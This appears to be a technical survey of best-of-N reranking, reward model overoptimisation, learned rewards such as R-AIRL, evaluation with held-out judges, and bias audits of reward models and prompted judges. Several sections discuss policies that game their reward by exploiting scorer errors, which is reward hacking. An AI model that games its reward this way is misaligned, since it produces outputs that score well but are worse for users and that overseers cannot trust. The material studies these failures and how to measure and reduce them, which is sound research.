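For N = 16 the formula gives about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound for every policy. The true value can be much lower if the policy has few distinct responses. For a policy that answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the KL divergence is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large N is.

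Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N in their 2020 work on training language models to summarise, and gave this formula. The 2021 paper on WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, gave an efficient way to measure the results. The method scores a pool of $m$ samples once and sorts them by score. The $i$-th lowest is the best of a random subset of size $n$ with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{m}{n}$. With four samples and $n = 2$, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A single pool is therefore enough to compute the average result for every $n$ up to $m$.

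### What an imperfect scorer gains

Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, both measured in standard deviations from their means. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is $\rho s$, so the expected gain from best-of-N is $\rho$ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 16, this expected maximum is 1.77, so with $\rho = 0.5$ the expected gain is 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 standard deviations.

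A different, hypothetical scorer measures quality perfectly, except that 1% of responses contain a glitch that earns them the highest score. The glitch is unrelated to quality, so these responses are average. Best-of-N improves on a single random sample only if none of the N samples has the glitch, which happens with probability $0.99^N$.

| N | KL bound, nats | Gain, perfect scorer | Gain, correlation 0.5 | Gain, perfect except for the glitch |
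|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.00 |

The glitchy scorer picks the better response in 99% of randomly chosen pairs, and the noisy scorer in only 67%. But at N = 100 the noisy scorer is the better reranker. A large N selects responses from the very top of the ranking, and accuracy on random pairs is a poor predictor of their quality.

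The same thing happens with *heavy-tailed* errors, which are extreme much more often than normally distributed errors. As N grows, the highest score increasingly comes from one huge error rather than high quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated this by adding random errors to random quality values and selecting the highest sum, with N from 1 to 65,536. The quality of the selected sample rose steadily with N when errors were normal, but never rose clearly above average when they came from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean.

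*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) is more reassuring about best-of-N than about RL with a KL penalty. Under a KL penalty, a policy can concentrate on a few responses with extremely high scores while adding little KL divergence. Best-of-N can't do this because it makes no response more than N times as likely. The paper shows that the expected score then grows only like a power of log N, provided that extreme rewards become rare fast enough. The Lévy distribution violates this condition, so the two results are compatible. Limiting the score also doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

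### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured how real reward models behave under best-of-N selection. Having people judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This *gold* model labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then used the proxies for best-of-N and RL, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

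Gold scores first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ measured from the initial policy, and the initial policy's average score set to 0, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that differ between the two methods and between proxies. The team chose the first curve using N up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions with N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

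The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain disappears at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With coefficients like these, setting N too high mostly wastes computation. RL can move the policy much further from its starting point, so it can do more damage.

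Gao and colleagues associate $\alpha$ with the loss that occurs when the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise. Part of every gain in the proxy score is then noise, but the gold score never falls. For example, noise with three times the variance of the gold score gives a correlation of 0.5, and a proxy gain of 4 points then means a true gain of 1 point. They associate $\beta$ with falls in the gold score, which they think come mostly from the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they held up better under strong selection. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance.

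When the team replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger policy gained less from optimisation against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Overoptimisation therefore seems to depend more on the reward model than on the policy. If so, a developer could reuse a safe setting with a different policy, but the evidence is limited to two policies from the same family.

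#### Best-of-N and RL compared

At equal KL divergence, RL gained less than best-of-N and also overoptimised less. KL is a poor measure for this comparison because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to reward. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and RL eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-N. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that RL reached at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

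Their RL curve also supports updating the reward along with the policy. Suppose developers collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model $k$ times, and each round covers a distance of $d/k$ with the same coefficients. The total gain is then $d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$, which is $\beta d\log k$ more than with a frozen reward. This calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, and the team did not test it.

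Reranking can help less than expected after RL, because RL makes a policy's samples more alike. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with RL on the share of tests its programs passed. On one set of programming problems, the share it solved with a single attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts, which is the most any reranker could achieve with those samples, fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. To address this, the team trained the policy on the highest reward among $k$ samples. This raised the best-of-$k$ result by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods, but it fits the policy to one particular use.

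#### How much data a larger N needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more than

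$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the others. A well-informed policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ draws. In this model, raising $N$ far beyond the number of relevant comparisons does not help.

The team tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score over all $N$. For the smallest proxy, as the number of comparisons $M$ went from 600 to 300,000, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two logarithmic rules. Either way, the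 returns to more data diminish steeply. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

### Choosing N, and safer ways to select

Theory from 2025 and 2026 describes what a developer loses by choosing N badly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-N with some better policy $\pi^*$ and call the shortfall in true reward the regret. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the reward model on the sampling policy's responses (the root of the mean squared error), and let $C$ be the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the responses of $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the sampling policy gives 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, for rewards between 0 and 1,

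$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as N grows because the samples are more likely to include a good response. The second term arises because best-of-N makes each response at most N times as likely, and so multiplies the mean squared error by at most N. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the second term is 0.2 at N = 16 and 0.5 at N = 100.

Even with the best N, the regret can be as large as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves about $\varepsilon$ for a fixed $C$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would cost 0.01 in one case and 0.001 in the other. Huang and colleagues reach the lower figure with an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. It returns a response with probability proportional to

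$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda,\ 0\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and the cut-off $\lambda$ depends on how cautious the developer wants to be. Above the cut-off, a response's chances grow in proportion to its score, so one absurdly high score cannot take over completely. More samples then make the method more exact without making it greedier. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy with best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy with the new algorithm did not fall.

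Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N, the simpler method. Block is an author of both papers. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the returned response beats a fresh sample from the policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two samples in the wrong order. Under these measures, no method that works from samples and scores can guarantee a much higher win rate than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

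However bad a response is, it counts as only one lost comparison in the win rate, but a disastrous one can greatly lower average reward. Win rate is a sensible target for a chatbot's style but would be a poor one for medical advice.

Too large an $N$ still does harm under both measures. As an easy fix, Sriraman and Block propose choosing a number $M$ and returning a random response from the top $N/M$ samples. In the glitch example, best-of-1,600 almost always returns a glitch. With $M = 16$, the method picks at random from the top 100 samples, about 16 of which have the glitch, and the average gain is about 1.7 standard deviations. The developer must still choose $M$, but can then raise $N$ freely.

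*Soft best-of-N* also randomises, choosing among the samples with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where a smaller $\lambda$ makes the choice greedier. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the gap between the resulting distribution and the optimal policy under a KL penalty shrinks like 1/N. The number of samples needed to make the gap small depends heavily on $\lambda$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and N = 16, the paper's bound on the gap is 0.02 nats with $\lambda = 1$ but 5.8 nats with $\lambda = 0.1$. Soft best-of-N reproduces the effect of RL without training, including RL's vulnerability to errors in the reward.

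Other variants change the scorer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models with calibrated weights, which reduced reward hacking in maths and in questions about images. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces the single score with a model that compares two responses at a time. It looks for a response, or a random mix of responses, to which no alternative in the sample is preferred. This makes sense when preferences are circular, because no score can represent them.

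### R-AIRL: reranking with a reward learned from demonstrations

The rewards above were learned from comparisons. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar instead learned a reward from worked solutions and used it for training, reranking and finding errors. Their method, Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL), alternates between training the reward and training a policy, as GAIL does. Their work therefore tests whether a reward trained alongside a policy is still useful after training.

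#### Training sets and critic

With text, a GAIL discriminator can succeed by recognising the expert's style, which says nothing about whether the reasoning is right. R-AIRL therefore sorts solutions differently:

- **Positive examples** are the expert's solutions, plus the policy's own solutions that end in the same answer as the expert's.
- **Negative examples** are the policy's solutions that end in a different answer, plus expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a flipped arithmetic sign or an altered number.

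Both sets contain text by the policy and text in the expert's style, so style is a poor clue to which set a text belongs to. Late in training, when GAIL's discriminator can no longer rank samples, R-AIRL's critic can still learn from the policy's remaining mistakes. Storing solutions from recent training steps further reduces the critic's dependence on the current policy.

The *critic* is a language model that outputs, for each token, the probability $D$ that the solution so far belongs to the positive set. The token's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and a solution's reward is an average of its token rewards. The team trained three versions, applying the labels to only the last token (*sparse*), every fifteenth token (*interval*) or every token (*dense*).

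In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, reranking GSM8K solutions raised accuracy by 4 percentage points when the critic learned only to separate expert solutions from the policy's. Sorting by answer increased the gain to 8 points, and adding all the deliberate errors increased it to 18. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54.

#### Training and reranking results

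The main experiments used three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions: GSM8K, MedReason (medical exams) and MMLU-Pro (mixed academic subjects). In 7 of the 9 combinations of model and question set, training with at least one of the three versions of the learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B solved 70.1% of GSM8K problems after fine-tuning and 85.8% after training with the sparse reward, but only 38.4% with the dense reward. The team attributes such failures to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

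In the reranking tests, each critic judged the solutions of its own policy. Choosing among 16 solutions by reward beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The median gain was 2.5 points. The largest was 17.4 points, for the dense policy that had solved 38.4%. Reranking raised its score to 55.7%, still far below what the fine-tuned model achieves with a single attempt.

The critic in that case scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 71% of the time, only slightly more often than the sparse critic (70%), which gained only 3.0 points on the same problems. The sparse critic gained less because its policy had fewer mistakes left to correct. A reranking gain therefore depends on the policy's room for improvement as well as the quality of the reward. PARED, another learned reward, also shows a gap between accuracy as a classifier and gain from reranking.

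Reranking solutions from other policies is a harder test of a reward model. Fanconi and colleagues used interval critics to rerank solutions by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The critics were built on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and each was trained on one of the three question sets. All 18 combinations of critic and question set beat random choice, including the 12 in which the critic had trained on different questions. The largest gains across question sets were 12.1 points for the Llama critics and 13.0 for the Qwen3 critics. Although R-AIRL trains the reward together with a policy, the reward was therefore still useful beyond its own policy, base model and subject.

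#### Finding errors

To test whether the reward can locate a mistake, the team took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or operator in each and left the final answer as it was. They then looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. With the interval critic built on Llama3.1-8B, the drop was within seven tokens of the change 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The dense version offers stronger evidence, because its drop was within one token of the change 65.8% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

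However, the changes resemble the deliberate errors in the critic's training data. A policy's natural mistakes, such as setting up the wrong equation, may be harder to find, and the team gives only individual examples of them.

### Against majority voting

Where answers can be compared, *majority voting*, which samples N solutions and returns the most common answer, is usually a stronger baseline than random choice and needs no reward model. Fanconi and colleagues compared the methods on solutions by fine-tuned models that were not used in R-AIRL's training. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, which starts at 70.1%, the gains with the sparse critic were as follows, in percentage points.

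| N | Highest probability under the policy | Majority vote | Highest reward | Vote weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

With two samples, voting cannot settle a disagreement, and nearly all of the gain comes from the reward. With more samples, voting overtakes the reward. The comparison covers 18 combinations of two question sets, three base models and three versions of the critic. Choosing the sample with the highest reward beat voting in all 18 at N = 2 but in only 5 at N = 16.

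The mathematics of best-of-N suggests why. Each extra sample makes a vote a better estimate of the policy's most common answer, and one strange solution hardly affects it. Choosing the highest reward depends on a single solution, so each extra sample is also another chance for a large scoring error. Weighting votes by reward avoids this dependence by combining evidence from many solutions, and it beat plain voting in 15 of the 18 cases at N = 16. However, the advantage was often below one point, which may not justify training and running a critic.

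A reward model should matter more for tasks such as essays or open-ended advice, where no two responses are the same and voting is therefore impossible. R-AIRL's results don't extend to such tasks, because its training method sorts solutions by whether their answers match the expert's. When the expert is right, this amounts to marking each solution right or wrong. The team also used accuracy on held-out questions to choose which version of each model to keep. So although R-AIRL needs no external checker during training, it relies on known answers. A developer who has these answers can also use them directly as the reward, which trained a better policy in all nine combinations the team compared.

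## Scoring policies, training data and safety properties

Reranking compares one policy's answers to a single prompt. Choosing between two policies, selecting training data and blocking harmful outputs all use scores from many prompts, and sometimes the scored outputs come from a policy trained with the same reward model. The scorer can be a trained reward model or a *prompted judge*, a general-purpose language model given grading instructions in its prompt.

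### Comparing two policies

To compare two policies, a developer gives both the same $n$ prompts and scores every response. If $d_i$ is the score difference on prompt $i$, the average lead and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The range $\bar d \pm 2\,\mathrm{SE}$ is roughly a 95% confidence interval. Sharing the prompts cancels the constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined for each prompt, and most of the variation in difficulty.

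Suppose policy A scores 2 points higher than policy B on 30 of 100 prompts, and B scores 0.5 points higher on the other 70. A's average lead is 0.25 points even though B wins 70% of the prompts. The standard error is 0.115, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.48. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, people would prefer A's answer 88% of the time on the 30 prompts and 38% of the time on the others, or 53% overall. The developer should read A's answers to those 30 prompts, because A may be much better at some kind of task, or its high scores may come from a flaw in the reward model.

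The interval accounts only for the variation from sampling prompts. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers commonly treat the judge as perfectly accurate and ignore uncertainty about its quality. Adding more prompts does not reduce this uncertainty.

The scorer's accuracy on single answers also doesn't show whether it ranks policies correctly, because its errors may favour one policy. Suppose policy A's answer is better than policy B's on 60% of prompts and the scorer is right 80% of the time. If the scorer is equally likely to err whichever policy's answer is better, A's measured win rate is 56% and the ranking is still correct. If all the errors favour B, A's measured win rate is 40% and the ranking reverses. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, therefore argue for testing judges on how well they rank whole systems. Earlier tests ignored which system each response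 came from.

### Grading a policy with its own reward

A reward model's score is the sum of true quality and the model's error. Training a policy on the score raises whichever is easier to raise. When the same reward model then compares that policy with another one, the trained policy's lead includes every error it has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores kept rising after gold scores, which stood in for true quality, had started to fall.

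*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models for generated websites. One scores the website's code, and the other scores only a recording of a program clicking and typing on the site. A copy of the same 9-billion-parameter model was trained on each reward. Each policy scored higher on its own reward model, so neither score could show which policy was better. Measures outside both rewards were more useful. The policy trained on recordings produced sites that built successfully 88.5% of the time, against 81.3% for the other policy, and it wrote 35.7% less code. Shorter code isn't always better, but reward models that score code are known to give longer code higher scores.

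#### A held-out reward model

A common remedy is to train on one reward model and evaluate with another, which works to the extent that the two make different errors. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, a policy that gains 2 points by exploiting the first model's errors will still appear to gain 1 point on the second, on average.

*Helping or Herding?* argues that an earlier experiment of this kind may have understated reward hacking, because the reward models used for training and measurement came from base models with the same pretraining data. In the paper's own experiments, reward models that differed in pretraining made better ensembles than those that differed only in later training, but the models in these ensembles still shared some errors, which policies exploited.

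Using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis by Kohli of nine frontier judges from seven model families, which found that they were worth only about two independent votes. The calculation uses a formula from survey statistics,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For nine judges to be worth two, $\rho$ must be about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 votes. A panel also cannot detect an error that all its members make.

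A held-out judge can still show what behaviour the training reward reinforces. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies that answer questions about images, and uses a separate 235-billion-parameter judge only for evaluation. One of its measures covers only the cases where the training reward scores the policy's answer after RL higher than its answer before RL. The judge then determines what share of these apparent improvements are hacks. A high share means that the reward itself favours hacking, and that the hacking is not just a general effect of training.

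#### Human spot checks

People can check a sample of the scores, but a small sample reveals only gross failures, not modest biases. With 100 checked comparisons, the margin of error on an agreement rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points. There is also a theoretical result that a small amount of human labelling cannot in general make up for the errors of a judge that is no more capable than the model it evaluates, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* attributes to Dorner and colleagues.

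The checked sample should also come from the policies under comparison. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge with human ratings on 2,830 pairs of answers, and they agreed on the better answer 97.5% of the time. However, the team had written each pair so that one answer met the user's stated needs and the other avoided them. The judge then graded policies trained with RL, whose outputs can be strange in ways that these pairs are not. The 97.5% figure is therefore probably an upper estimate of how often the judge would agree with people about those outputs.

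### How well benchmarks predict usefulness

The simplest test of a reward model is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. *Best-of-N accuracy* is a harder test because the correct answer must beat several wrong ones. With four answers, a model with 90% pairwise accuracy would pick the correct one about 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent.

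*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark based on best-of-four accuracy. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that models trained on them. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one correct and three incorrect answers, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

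The ties domain tests how far apart scores are, as well as their order. The question "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the gaps among the right answers. Otherwise RL would push a policy towards whichever colour scored highest.

#### After reranking and after RL

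Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy, on seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark that tests reward models on subtle errors and varied styles, also found that reward models with higher scores gave larger reranking gains in code and maths.

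Results after RL were much less predictable. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models produced poor policies, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The team therefore advises developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top model itself. A reward model can suit some policies better than others even when its formula contains no policy, which is an important limit on reuse.

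Two studies from 2026 report even weaker correlations.

| Study | Benchmark measure | Reward models | Correlation after reranking | Correlation after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly best-of-four accuracy | 113 for reranking, 17 for RL | 0.87 | Weak, with a plateau |
| Ma and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy on personal preferences | 6 | 0.26 (ranks) | 0.37 (ranks) |
| Lai and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy on three benchmarks | 7 | Not tested | 0.22 to 0.38 |
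| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy with sound reasons | 7 | Not tested | 0.92 to 0.96 |

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Their benchmark correlated more strongly with performance in reranking and RL than two older personalised benchmarks did (0.03 to 0.14), and they conclude that it predicts this performance well. Six reward models are too few to support that conclusion, and one of them largely determines the result. That model had the lowest average accuracy, 54%, but came second in both reranking and RL. Leaving it out raises the rank correlations to 0.70 for reranking and 0.90 for RL.

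In raw scores, choosing the best of 16 answers improved on the starting policy with all six reward models, but two of the six policies were worse than the starting policy after RL. The team had set the KL penalty to zero, so the policies could drift away from responses that the reward models could score accurately.

#### Right answers for wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied *generative reward models*, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The team then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but scores on outside tests collapsed for the policy trained with RRM-32B and kept improving for the one trained with Qwen3-14B.

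A reward model can choose the better answer for an unsound reason. In one example, a user is upset after a bad presentation, and the better answer is kind while the worse one is clinical, but a reward model may pick the kind answer because it has bullet points. The team calls this *spurious correctness* and measured it by having Gemini-3-Pro compare each model's reasons with reference reasons. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can easily learn to add bullet points, so a reward model that favors them is dangerous in training even if it is accurate on a benchmark.

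Counting only choices with sound reasons raised the correlation with RL results above 0.9, but this analysis also depends heavily on one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation in the published HelpSteer3 figures is 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for accuracy with sound reasons. Ordinary accuracy ranked the other six reward models quite well but did not predict the one collapse, which is the failure developers most need to avoid.

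Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and also graded every model against them, including itself, so the measurement is circular. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on all three benchmarks, between 1.6% and 5.6%, but its first place deserves little weight.

### Safety scorers and audits

A single score for helpfulness and safety hides trade-offs between them. A refusal may be the safer answer but the less helpful one, and annotators who give one overall preference will weigh the two differently. Two projects from 2023 used separate scorers. In one, Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Training used the safety score when the prompt concerned a safety topic or when that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise, so an answer's helpfulness could not make up for a very low safety score.

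Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University, trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a *cost model* $c$ for harm, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward subject to the constraint that its average cost is at most zero. It trains the policy on $r - \lambda c$, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above zero and lowering it once the cost is below zero. Annotators compare answers and also label each one safe or unsafe. The labels set the cost model's zero point at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which comparisons alone could not do.

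The same zero point matters for **screening outputs**, where a system blocks or escalates any response beyond a cut-off. This is difficult even for an accurate scorer when harmful responses are rare. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the scorer catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, only about one flag in 22 is correct. A system could use this scorer to select responses for a person or a slower model to examine, but if it blocked everything flagged, most of the blocked responses would be harmless.

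#### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually well-documented audit of a harmless fault. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

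To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from RL training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This test needs only stored outputs and a scorer that can run on them, so a developer can repeat it for any suspected bias.

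The Nerdy reward applied only when that personality was active, but mentions of creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate when the personality was inactive. OpenAI attributes the spread partly to using some RL outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which taught later models the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model also overused the words, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

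The effects of a biased reward can therefore persist after the reward is removed. The same would apply to a biased reward model used to select training data, because the selected examples would still reflect its bias. Recording which scorer produced or selected each example would make it easier to clean up the data.

#### Testing a scorer for bias

A developer can also audit a reward model before using it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, take pairs of answers with known human preferences and add something irrelevant. For example, they make the worse answer sound more confident or cite an authority. They then measure the share of originally correct choices that become wrong, which they call the *bias sensitivity rate*, for seven trained reward models and eleven judges that write out their verdicts.

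This audit can show differences between reward models that an accuracy benchmark would miss. Two models built on Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on the unaltered pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%. After the changes, the first reversed 23.3% of its correct choices and the second 11.4%.

In a test of racial bias, adding a statement such as "I am black" to the start of the better answer reversed between 18% and 55% of the seven reward models' correct choices. This is worrying if such models are used to train chatbots, but it may overstate discrimination. A statement of identity is irrelevant to most answers, and a reward model might penalise any irrelevant opening. Repeating the test with a neutral but equally irrelevant sentence would help distinguish between the two explanations.

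An auditor can also read the reasons that a generative reward model gives for its choices, as Lai and colleagues did. These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but their link to RL results suggests they contain useful information. An ordinary reward model returns only a number, so testing it means changing its inputs or examining its internal computations.

#### What a separate scorer allows

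A separate reward model with a version number lets a developer do several things that are hard when the standard exists only in a policy's weights:

- score an archive of old outputs with two versions and read the cases where they disagree;
- test a new version on known biases before it trains anything;
- remove or replace one scorer, such as the Nerdy reward, and keep the others;
- give the scorer to an outside auditor without giving away the policy.

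A policy trained with DPO has only its implicit reward, which changes with every further round of training. To correct one criterion, the developer has to collect new comparisons and train the policy again. A separate scorer mainly makes a fault easier to find and less likely to return, but the developer still has to retrain the policy if it has already learned the fault.

### Trained reward models and prompted judges

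None of these advantages requires a *trained* reward model. A prompted judge is also separate from the policy, and developers can change its standard by editing a few sentences instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. Developers now use prompted judges and written rubrics for much of the scoring described in this section, so the case for trained reward models depends on accuracy, cost and bias.

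#### Accuracy

In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, a trained 8-billion-parameter reward model scores higher than much larger prompted models from 2025. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for ties, where the result also reflects the size of the gaps between the answers' scores.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | Claude Opus 4 (prompted) |
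|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The trained model's lead was largest on safety and staying on topic, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly better at maths, where checking an answer requires working through the problem.

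Better prompting has since closed much of the gap. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) added written criteria to the prompt and combined several judgements of each answer. This raised accuracy on 1,753 RewardBench 2 examples by 13.5 percentage points to 85.8%. These examples differ slightly from those used for the table, so the results do not show that the prompted judge is now ahead, but the scores are close.

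Small models can be poor judges when prompted without further training. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 models of at most 8 billion parameters to judge four of the RewardBench 2 domains. Their average accuracy was between 17% and 21%, depending on the prompt, which is worse than guessing. The trained Skywork model averages 82% on the same domains. A limit of 512 tokens per judgement may have hurt models that reason at length, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. The team also tested its own method, in which the small model guesses the instruction from the answer and the guess is compared with the real instruction. This reached 34.5% without any training.

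Chi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 20,160 human votes about websites. On later votes, it predicted the preferred site between 70% and 71% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best prompted judge. The team chose the prompted judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly for their low price, so a stronger judge might have outperformed the reward model.

Prompted judges did better on personal preferences. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy in all three subject areas of Ma and colleagues' comparison, from 72% to 76%. Its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99% when it received the user's actual criteria as a rubric. A judge can therefore gain a lot from knowing what the user wants. But this result overstates the benefit of rubrics in general, because the team used Gemini-3-Flash to generate the answer pairs from those same criteria, and most real requests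 come with no such list.

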